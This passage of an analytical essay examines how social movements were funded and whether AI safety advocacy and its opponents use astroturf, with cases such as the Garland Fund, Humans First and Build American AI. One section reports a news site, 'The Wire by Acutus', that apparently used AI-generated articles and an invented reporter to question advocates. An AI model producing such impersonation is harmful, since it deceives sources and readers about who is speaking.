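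Fincke wrote for fundraisers and chose successes that might inspire them, and the Birmingham figures come from the movement itself. Towns where collections raised little are less likely to appear in such accounts. But the cases show that a boycott or a series of lawsuits could run for years mostly on small gifts from poor people. Churches made this possible because they already had a meeting place, a trusted leader and a habit of giving.

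### Did the Garland Fund capture the NAACP?

Charles Garland at first refused a million-dollar inheritance because he objected to the system that had produced it. Roger Baldwin, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to give it to radical causes instead, and the Garland Fund opened in 1922. Garland told its directors not to use their grants to control anyone's policy. That year the fund gave the NAACP $2,500 to campaign for the anti-lynching bill, which was already the NAACP's priority.

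In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to support only projects that they or their committees had sponsored. A committee then proposed that the NAACP run a campaign of lawsuits costing about $300,000, with only $10,000 of it for work on lynching. In 1930 the board approved a $100,000 version, which covered segregated schools, railway carriages, housing and the exclusion of Black people from juries, but no longer included work on lynching.

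Francis describes what happened to the NAACP as "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to influence what a movement's organisations work on. The evidence comes from two archives. Francis read the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often the board discussed racial violence, education, labor and voting. The board discussed racial violence most often every year until 1931, when discussion of education began to rise sharply.

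Morris Ernst, a director of the Garland Fund, wrote in March 1930 to complain that Walter White of the NAACP was slow to send a budget. White replied that the NAACP had already set out its costs, and asked Ernst to say exactly what he wanted. When White finally sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, he added that he had "no pride of authorship".

Witt has argued almost the opposite, that the NAACP's leaders quietly turned the Fund's money towards their own existing agenda (exchange summarised in Ernst, 2020, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*). James Weldon Johnson helped to lead the NAACP and sat on the Fund's board, so influence could run both ways. The Fund was also badly divided. It approved the grant by six votes to five, with Communist directors and their allies, including Baldwin, opposed. Witt now thinks who captured whom matters less than how the Fund's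 grantees changed one another. Black organisations learned from industrial unions how to organise, and the unions learned how much white workers' racism hindered them.

Francis argues convincingly that the grant changed the NAACP's direction. The letters are better evidence for this than the minutes, because a board naturally talks more about schools once it has money and lawyers for school cases, whether or not anyone forced the choice. The Depression also contributed to some of the narrowing. It cut the value of the Fund's investments, and the directors eventually approved just $10,000. The NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, then decided that this was not enough for both transport and schools.

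The lawsuits led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. Francis thinks the decision would never have happened without the Garland money. That is hard to prove, because the NAACP's membership grew from about 50,000 in 1940 to roughly 450,000 in 1946, and those members might have paid for such a campaign later. The case does show that a membership base gives limited protection against donors' influence. The NAACP had branches and a record of victories, yet it still changed its plans to get the largest grant it had ever been offered, because its members' money did not cover what its leaders wanted to do.

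### The foundation grants of the 1960s

Foundations became important to the civil-rights movement much later than churches did, but a few gave money before the wave of protest began. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* traces some of these grants to 1953, when the Field Foundation began to support the NAACP and two Chicago foundations paid for voter education at the Highlander Center in Tennessee. Highlander trained activists, and Rosa Parks attended a workshop there a few months before her arrest set off the Montgomery boycott. None of these early donors created the churches or NAACP branches that sustained the protests.

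The sociologist Herbert Haines tracked the finances of seven civil-rights organisations from the 1950s to 1970, and University of Wisconsin–Madison slides chart his results. Funding rose both for the movement as a whole and for its moderate organisations, which Haines attributes partly to pressure from more radical groups. The money was very unevenly spread. At its peak the National Urban League received more than $10 million a year, while none of the other six ever passed $3.5 million.

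Haines studied what he called exogenous income, or money from outside the movement. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, lists its sources, which include individuals, churches and labor unions as well as foundations and corporations. The category is useful for seeing whether outsiders gave more as protest grew, but it is too broad to serve as a total for elite philanthropy.

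Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested the two predictions about timing more directly in 1986. They compared newspaper records of protests with records of grants and found that mobilisation came before the grants. Most of the elite money went to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and it declined after 1973, when there was less disruption. This is strong evidence against the idea that foundations started the movement. It fits better with the idea that donors responded to a movement that was already disruptive and chose which parts of it to support.

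Jenkins and Eckert called the effect on the movement "channeling". Funders can channel a movement without asking any organisation to change its positions. If they fund moderate groups but not radical ones, the moderates can hire more staff and do more, and the movement as a whole becomes more moderate. Capture, as Francis uses the word, instead involves pressure on a particular organisation's agenda.

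The Ford Foundation's choices in the late 1960s look like channeling. Its largest civil-rights grants went to the Urban League and the NAACP, and the Rockefeller Archive Center found that Ford generally preferred established organisations that worked on education and the law. Ford did consider more confrontational groups. Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* reports that a Ford officer, Christopher Edley, visited Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and came back pessimistic about funding any of them.

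Ford later supported CORE. Francis cites Robert Allen, who argued that Ford used its grants to tame the organisation and move it from black power towards black capitalism.

Jenkins and Eckert's findings do not support the harshest version of this criticism. Some funders knowingly gave to militant groups and seem to have wanted to help them, and the grants did not appear to distract the movement from the more militant black power agenda. Channeling changed which organisations prospered, but it did not stop others from pursuing a different approach.

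SNCC's leaders had to decide whether to take foundation money. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023) describes SNCC as mostly Southern Black students and recent graduates, who led many of the sit-ins, Freedom Rides and voter registration drives. In the 1960s foundations offered to fund voter registration through the Voter Education Project. James Forman, who ran SNCC, later called the project a "tax dodge" by foundations that wanted to register Democratic voters. But *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* also reports that he felt justified in taking the money, because SNCC could use it to work in rural areas where repression was worst and to expose how officials denied Black people the vote.

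The Voter Education Project is probably the best example of donors strengthening a movement's base. According to a description of Evan Faulkenbury's history *Poll Power*, the project paid for fuel, rallies, volunteers' food and canvassers' wages, mostly in places where people were already campaigning. Conservatives in Congress then used tax law to restrict it. Outside money helped local groups do more of what they had chosen to do, but it also gave opponents a way to attack them.

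Foundations may not be the only reason that movements become more moderate. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1977 that poor people win concessions mainly through disruption, and that building formal organisations makes them less disruptive, whoever funds them. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison slides, a long debate over this ended in the view that organisations do tame movements but sometimes help them win. Suzanne Staggenborg's research on American abortion-rights groups found that professional staff helped organisations survive unfavourable periods and form coalitions, but that these staff also preferred conventional tactics.

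### The campaigns against nuclear weapons

Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) started in 1958 and became famous for its marches to and from the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. By 1979 it had only about 4,000 national members. That year NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe, and by 1984 CND had about 100,000 national members. Many more people belonged only to local groups.

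The campaign's national members paid a subscription. Even at an average of £5 each, 100,000 members would have provided £500,000 a year, so the campaign could grow without a wealthy founder. But members had joined because they feared nuclear war, and many left as the Cold War wound down. A membership base can disappear almost as fast as a donor's goodwill, particularly if fear is the only thing members have in common. Unions are steadier because wages and working conditions give people a reason to stay.

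In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Activists took the idea to local voters, who approved it in several western Massachusetts districts that November and at well over a hundred Vermont town meetings in March 1982. On 12 June up to a million people rallied against the arms race in New York. In November the freeze won in eight of the nine states that voted on it.

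The freeze also had rich supporters. The businessman Harold Willens led and helped finance the campaign for the California ballot measure. The Ploughshares Fund, which began in 1981, raised money from private donors for work against nuclear weapons. The much larger MacArthur Foundation and Carnegie Corporation expanded their nuclear programmes in the mid-1980s, after the huge rally, and gave much of the money to researchers and policy institutes. Some sympathetic patrons gave early, and the biggest foundations came in once the public was already alarmed, which looks similar to what Jenkins and Eckert found for civil rights.

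A movement with enthusiastic local members may still struggle to fund a national office. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list, Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman found this problem in a very different organisation, the anti-communist John Birch Society. Activists join to do something where they live and may resent sending money to headquarters. A national office needs professionals who can deal with the government, and the people most willing to pay for them are often donors who never attend a meeting, so an organisation may find it hard to be strong both locally and nationally. The freeze campaign had hundreds of local groups, but its national organisers still had reason to seek larger gifts.

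### Which part of the contrast survives?

AI safety advocacy has relied on patrons from the start, which was common among Walker's citizen groups. It compares less well with mass movements than with these Washington interest groups. The NAACP had been recruiting members for 13 years before it received its first foundation grant. Black churches had been taking collections for generations before being asked to support a bus boycott. In AI safety, large donors were paying for institutes, fellowships and policy work before there were many ordinary people to join.

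Having members before outside donors matters because the organisation can then carry on if it refuses a donor's demands. Shuttlesworth's movement in Birmingham could have lost every outside donor and kept about five-sixths of its income. A think tank that gets nearly all its money from one foundation would have to close or find another patron. This advantage shouldn't be overstated, since the NAACP had members first and its leaders still reshaped their plans to suit the Garland Fund. But the NAACP would still have had its branches if the Fund had withdrawn.

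Comparing AI safety only with movements that people remember could also mislead. Historians write about the Montgomery bus boycott partly because many people took part and won. Causes that stayed small, or that succeeded quietly with money from a few patrons, attract less attention. The Garland Fund was little known for decades, even though it helped pay for the legal campaign that led to *Brown*. Patron-funded advocacy may have a better record than a list of famous mass movements would suggest.

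AI safety's founders also had fewer existing social ties to build on. The sociologist John McCarthy compared the two sides of the American abortion debate in the early 1980s and found that their finances reflected their supporters' social ties. Opponents of abortion met at church, so they had plenty of volunteers and relatively little money. Supporters of abortion rights had no such meeting place and depended on gifts from scattered donors. People who worry about AI are mostly in the same position, but their lack of members is still a weakness when their advocates need people to act.

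Students for a Democratic Society is the best precedent for starting with patrons and finding members later. It began as the student branch of the League for Industrial Democracy, a small socialist organisation funded mainly by private gifts that had once received support from the Garland Fund. About 150 activists approved the student group's manifesto in 1962, and within four years it had 20,000 members, so patron funding does not rule out rapid growth. But the group recruited on campuses, where people already lived and studied together, and it still depended on union grants after it grew.

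## Is AI safety advocacy astroturf?

Most AI safety advocacy is not astroturf. It depends on a few very rich donors, but they mainly fund think tanks, fellowships and lobbying organisations, which don't claim to be grassroots groups. The accusation is most plausible against Humans First, a populist group whose founders reportedly worked for an AI safety nonprofit and did not publicise the connection. There are clearer cases among the field's opponents. OpenAI reportedly set up a child-safety coalition without telling the groups it recruited, and a group with money from AI investors bought advertisements to sign up half a million "grassroots" supporters.

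### Five tests

Astroturf, which takes its name from a brand of artificial grass, is a campaign that imitates spontaneous public support while hiding its sponsor or misrepresenting its supporters. Five questions help to identify it:

- Do the organisers disclose who pays for the campaign?
- Do the participants hold the view themselves?
- Who decides the message?
- Does anyone pay the participants?
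- Are the numbers that the organisers claim real?

A campaign can do badly on one of these questions and still be genuine. Labor unions pay organisers, and their head offices often choose the slogans, but few people think the members are fake. Payment and central control matter mainly when the organisers conceal them. Hiding a sponsor or inventing supporters is more serious, because it can convince politicians that voters care about an issue when they may not.

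The tests apply only to campaigns that claim public support. A company that uses a registered lobbyist is not astroturfing, however much it spends, because whom the lobbyist works for is on public record.

### Congressional fellows and lobbyists

An early accusation concerned the Horizon Institute's fellows, whose salaries were funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). When Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government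 Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund fellows in Congress. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not direct fellows to particular offices, but he did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

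Both organisations have denied that they chose fellows for their views on long-term risk. However, in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it did not expect them to have any particular worldview.

The critics' complaint about disclosure is reasonable, since a voter who writes to a senator about AI should be able to find out who pays the person drafting the reply. But this was insider advocacy rather than astroturf, because the fellows did not pose as voters and Horizon listed their placements on its website.

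In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, emailed outside contacts a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the proposal was not yet final. This was close to the opposite of astroturfing, which fakes a public outcry, because the proposal went to officials in private.

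Politico's 2024 follow-up, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists and that each had spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of 2023. Critics called the lobbying a "smokescreen" that would distract Congress from job losses and discrimination while protecting large AI companies from competition. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, answered that the risks of AI were still neglected. The critics may be right about the policies, but registering as a lobbyist makes an organisation's activity more visible.

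### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks claimed that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, and in November 2025 he called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". His evidence included a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed "propaganda money" for the difference, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

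Sacks cannot infer from the gap between China and the United States alone that the donations caused it. The two countries also differ in their politics, media and recent economic growth, and he would need some way to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the donations.

How donors spent their money also counts against his explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026) reports that for about a decade they mainly tried to persuade elite institutions and put little into reaching the public. It also cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which people ranked extinction risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, people would probably worry most about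 the danger the donors cared about most.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a point similar to Roytburg's. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, and that the network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics think. Open Philanthropy said it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise.

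This defence was stronger in 2025 than it is now. After a researcher's widely read resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to the public had risen more in a week than in the previous year. Warnings of extinction are now reaching many more people, though that doesn't show the people who repeat them are insincere.

Weiss-Blatt claims, more carefully, that the field is a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. She is largely right about the money, but a movement can be top-down without being astroturf. Coefficient publicises many of its grants, and the think tanks on her map rarely claim to speak for large numbers of people.

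Some critics object to how closely the organisations depend on one another. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a loop in which philanthropists subsidise journalists, the journalists report alarming test results, and public fear gives more power to the people who run the tests. Some of the evaluators' donors have invested in AI companies, as the paper says, but its main example, METR, takes no money from the companies themselves. Such a loop could mislead the public even if everyone in it were honest and open about their funding, so the tests for astroturf would not detect it.

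OpenAI has also suspected its critics of working together. After Elon Musk sued the company over its restructuring, several nonprofits opposed the restructuring, and OpenAI sent subpoenas to some of them. One was Encode, an AI policy group that had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found the timing suspicious. But organisations that want strict oversight of AI would probably have objected to the restructuring anyway, and the lawsuit gave them an obvious time to do it.

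### Humans First

Humans First presents itself as a nonpartisan movement that will put AI's future "in the hands of everyday people". It holds town hall meetings and supports state laws on AI. Its critics say effective altruists built it to win over American conservatives, who tend to distrust effective altruism.

The fullest version of the charge is The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which makes these claims:

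- Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California while they worked at the Center for AI Safety, and did not advertise their jobs there. Two months later they set up a companion organisation to lobby.
- The Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving.
- The group's early Instagram account featured almost nobody except staff of organisations close to effective altruism.
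- Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, joined as a co-founder and gave the group credibility on the right. Humans First now calls him a senior fellow, and its website does not mention the original founders.

The Dossier also says that Allen came into contact with the field through Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), who invited him to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to a conference in New Orleans in January 2026. About 90 political and civic leaders attended the conference, which produced a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, signed it.

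The article is openly hostile and includes no reply from Humans First. It also claims much more than its evidence supports. It calls the group a vehicle for censorship but cites no proposal by the group to control what AI systems may say. It also never shows that Coefficient paid for Humans First, since a grant to someone's employer doesn't necessarily fund every project that person starts.

The conservatives involved appear to believe what they say. The Dossier itself accepts that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine, and complains that the organisers "harvested" views that already existed. Finding people who agree with you and giving them a platform is ordinary political organising.

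If The Dossier has its facts right, Humans First fit the definition of astroturf, at least when it launched, because professional advocates founded it in the name of ordinary people, didn't disclose whom they worked for, and had few ordinary people involved. A group can outgrow this by naming its founders and funders and recruiting members who have some say in what it does. Humans First would lose little by publishing those names, since its critics already have them.

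### Paid and trained video creators

AI safety groups have recently begun to pay for online videos. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley ran an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced creators and required them to devote 60% of their output in that period to AI's effects on society. FLI has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, the British lobbying group, sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow.

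ControlAI had a practical reason to pay for access to other people's audiences, because its own YouTube audience was small. The videos on its channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 combined, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

These creators do not always share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. He said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews he had done with critics of AI companies' hype and with people who fear extinction.

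The Frame Fellowship's rule was less restrictive than it might seem, because videos about automation at work counted towards the 60%. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly covers AI and jobs.

A sponsored video is advertising if viewers know that someone paid for it, but astroturf if the creator hides the payment and presents the message as a spontaneous change of heart. Nothing in the Inquirer's account shows that this happened. Fellowships carry a greater risk than single sponsored episodes, because a creator can easily label one video but may not mention a fellowship that influences many. AI safety groups could reduce this risk by publishing the name of every creator they support.

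### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly replied that Coxon was right. Coxon's posts had 173 million views within a few weeks.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks the public misunderstood the event. He believes Coxon had worried about AI catastrophe long before joining the industry, and chose his timing with help from effective altruists who knew how to attract the media (Goertzel 2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*). Goertzel still accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

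Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives a different explanation. Researchers had resigned over safety before with little public reaction, but by September the public was paying far more attention to AI. Lambert thinks Coxon did not foresee the reaction.

Both could be partly right, since friends can help someone write and publicise a statement without being able to arrange 173 million views. Either way, it was not astroturf. Coxon spoke under his own name about a belief he apparently held before anyone could have paid him for it, and he reportedly left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest. If he did have help with publicity, it would have been more open to say so, but few people who resign in protest list everyone who advised them.

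### Do safety warnings serve AI companies?

Critics also accuse safety advocates of serving the AI industry, whether or not they mean to. The concern is regulatory capture, in which companies get regulators to protect them from competition. Critics fear that warnings of catastrophe will lead to rules that only the largest AI companies can afford to follow.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made this argument to Politico about licences for advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's ties to the leading companies added to the suspicion. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require licences. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would fall on companies with vast resources, and so would help start-ups that built less dangerous systems. Several of the experts Politico consulted disagreed.

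Who is right depends on how the law is written. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but all of it for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. If the law applies only to models that cost more than $1 billion to train, the start-up pays nothing and Levine is right. But the start-up may face the same cost later, when it is ready to compete with the largest companies, so even a law with a high threshold could protect those companies.

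The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the idea that companies are behind the warnings, and gives three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

His first point is that independent experts are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Others have risked money to speak out, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who put about $2 million in shares at risk when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

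Alexander's second reason is that some company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a long discussion of AI catastrophe in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander's third reason is that such a plot would be a very stupid business strategy.

This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It does less to answer Raji, because capture can happen without a plot. Economists call some coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists", after the groups that backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers supported them for profit. The Baptists' sincerity did not reduce the bootleggers' profits. Similarly, Amodei could have been sincere in 2013 and still, in 2026, prefer the rules that suit Anthropic best.

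The survey is also limited evidence for Alexander's first claim, that independent experts are "just as concerned" as those in companies. Most of its respondents were academics, so it cannot show that the two groups are equally worried. Geoffrey Hinton, one of Alexander's examples of an independent expert, worked for Google until 2023. A 10% chance of disaster at some point is also compatible with the view, which the Inquirer attributes to most AI experts, that science does not support claims of imminent danger to humanity.

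The companies' political spending is a better reply to Raji than their leaders' sincerity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation. If strict rules would entrench OpenAI, he is funding opposition to his own company's interests. Anthropic is a harder case, because it has funded a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, and its rivals say those safeguards would help it. Anthropic says all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. One of its founders, Jack Clark, opposed licensing in 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

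Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that many safety advocates may be "too cozy" with AI companies to propose anything that would hurt the companies badly, though he does not think advocates raise the alarm to help them. This is more plausible than a plot because it doesn't require anyone to fake a belief, and it fits a field whose donors and staff often have friends, former colleagues or investments in the industry.

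### Build American AI

Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for light national regulation of AI in place of separate state laws. It had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, and it does not have to name its other donors. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and Leading the Future's leaders later said the number was close to 1 million.

Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* used data from Google and Meta to find out where these people came from. By early March 2026, the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect contact details. For a list of 500,000, that comes to between $1 and $1.20 a name. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

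The people on the list are probably real, and some of them may agree with the group, but they may not have known what they were joining. Some advertisements said "Congress must act now", which a viewer could easily take as a call for stricter rules, but the group's template letter asks legislators to remove unnecessary regulations.

A list of supporters can be useful even if few of them ever do anything. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, created a group called Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates and organised visits to Congress. The publication Transformer argues that the group allowed politicians and journalists to talk about "crypto voters" instead of a few rich executives. Chris Lehane, who is often credited with that strategy, now runs global affairs at OpenAI.

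Build American AI meets the definition of astroturf because it misrepresents its supporters. By the same standard, it would be just as misleading for an AI safety group such as PauseAI to call everyone who used its one-minute online tools a member. Transformer notes that Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. That slogan is misleading, but the group did not hide the donor or claim to have many supporters.

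### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations across the United States to endorse policies that closely resembled a California proposal OpenAI had backed. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, and OpenAI funded and directed it, according to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, which draws on reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

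Organisers told the Standard that nobody had mentioned OpenAI's role. At least two organisations withdrew their support when they learned of it, and one organiser described "a very grimy feeling". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group FairPlay, had refused to join after finding out who was behind it.

Wilkins does not include a response from OpenAI, and many of his sources' complaints are anonymous. If the account is accurate, this is the clearest case of astroturf in the debate. The organisations cared about children's safety, and OpenAI used their reputations to support its own proposals without telling them. Their withdrawal shows that what they hadn't been told mattered to them.

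### Acutus, the AI-generated news site

In early 2026, AI safety advocates began to receive emails from "Michael Chen", an almost certainly fictitious reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. PauseAI received questions about "escalating anti-AI radicalism", and Calvin, by then at Encode, received questions about an AI bill in Tennessee.

Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who investigated the site. Software for detecting AI-written text classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-generated, another 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human work (Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*). Detection software can be wrong, but Johnston also found better evidence in the site's publicly visible code, which included a button for generating a draft story and references to an "AI interviewer". Whoever ran the site typically published a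 story ten seconds after dealing with the last problem found by the automated editor. The editor rated 42 of the stories overall as still needing revision.

The site calls its work independent journalism but does not name an owner or editor. Real people gave it their views, including Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor who believed he was helping independent journalists. The site is therefore astroturf if the term covers invented reporters as well as invented citizens.

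The evidence about who paid for the site is much weaker. Only four posts on X linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote or shared two of them. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC whose main donors include Brockman. Johnston concludes from this that OpenAI's super PAC "may be" using the site.

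The links are suggestive, but none is a payment. Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun", and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the most direct tie is to Novus. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and many of the others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency firms or Republican Senate candidates. This looks more like the work of a public relations firm with several clients than a campaign by one AI company. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* overstates the evidence when it describes an ownership trail that appears to lead to OpenAI.

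### The posts after Coxon's resignation

Johnston later studied the criticism of AI safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, picked out dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left".

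All nine rose sharply after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Leading the Future, or to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helps fund Leading the Future (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). Others had ties to Innovation Council Action, a political group with Sacks's blessing, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. But Johnston also found prolific critics with no known connection to the industry, including a few on the left, and he acknowledges that AI safety groups are well funded too.

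The study shows that people with a stake in the industry did much to spread the criticism, but not that they pretended to be anyone else. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his data can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. One would also expect a sudden rise after a post with 173 million views, whether or not anyone coordinated the response. To make a case for astroturf, he would need evidence of secret payments or false identities. He says elsewhere that an anonymous account posted AI-generated attacks on him, which would be closer to the definition if someone proved who ran it.

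### How the cases compare

| Case | Did it disclose its sponsor? | Did participants share the view? | Who decided the message? | Did anyone pay participants? | Were the numbers real? | Astroturf? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows | Partly | Views varied | The offices they worked in, officially | Yes | Claimed none | No |
| Humans First | Reportedly not at launch | Apparently | Unclear | Unclear | Claimed none | At launch, if reports are right |
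| Sponsored safety videos | Depends on labelling | Not always | Creators and sponsors | Yes | Yes | No, if labelled |
| Coxon's resignation | No known sponsor | Yes | Apparently Coxon | No evidence | Yes | No |
| Build American AI | Partly | Unclear | Its organisers | No evidence | Real names, doubtful supporters | Yes |
| OpenAI's child-safety coalition | Reportedly not | On child safety, yes | OpenAI | No evidence | Real groups, misled | Yes, if reports are right |
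| Acutus | No | Its reporter was fake | Unknown | Unclear | Invented reporter | Yes, sponsor unproven |
| Posts after the resignation | Often posted openly | Probably | Unclear | No evidence | Yes | Not shown |

### Who funds the investigators?

Much of the evidence against the industry comes from people on the other side of the argument. Johnston runs The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes The Midas Project as an AI safety nonprofit. Johnston does not say in his article on Acutus who funds either one, and a reader complained about this in the comments. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, relies on philanthropy. Brad Carson, who told Transformer that Build American AI's list was "vaporware", helps lead Public First Action, which opposes Build American AI.

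The critics of AI safety are not neutral either. Sacks now has his own super PAC, according to the Inquirer. In its article on Humans First, The Dossier does not disclose who pays for its reporting, and the Foundation for Freedom Online asks readers for donations to support its campaigns.

An investigator's funding is a reason to check the evidence. Anyone can look up a company's incorporation papers or a super PAC's reported payments, and advertising platforms publish spending figures for political ads. Claims about who secretly directed a campaign are harder to check because they usually depend on a chain of acquaintances and clients. Both Johnston's case that OpenAI's allies paid for Acutus and The Dossier's case that Coefficient's money built Humans First have this weakness.

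## What does dependence on a few donors cost?

Dependence on a few donors affects what AI safety groups can work on, how long they survive, how much people trust them, and whether they have a fair claim to influence the law. The evidence is strongest for the first two effects. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, stopped funding several kinds of work because its leaders no longer wanted to answer for them. The damage to trust is less certain. People react badly to fake identities and foreign money, but that is weak evidence of how they see a rich domestic donor who gives openly.

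### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures described the change as small. The work it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It did not publish a list, so people who followed its grants compiled one from what they had heard. Their list included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

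Good Ventures also became more selective within AI safety. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* cites Oliver Habryka's statement that the foundation had stopped funding Lightcone Infrastructure, which he runs. Lightcone maintains the discussion site LessWrong, the main meeting place of the rationalists, a community that worried about AI long before most of the field's donors did.

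In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course, agreeing to fund work on digital minds again and to consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals on right-of-centre AI policy. Advocates who wanted to reach American conservatives had therefore faced a narrower choice of grants from the field's biggest funder while Republicans were winning the presidency and both houses of Congress.

Good Ventures said publicly that it had expanded too fast. Its leaders had to spend time on every new cause, it explained, and they wanted fewer strategies that they believed in more strongly. It also said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was probably leaving good opportunities unfunded.

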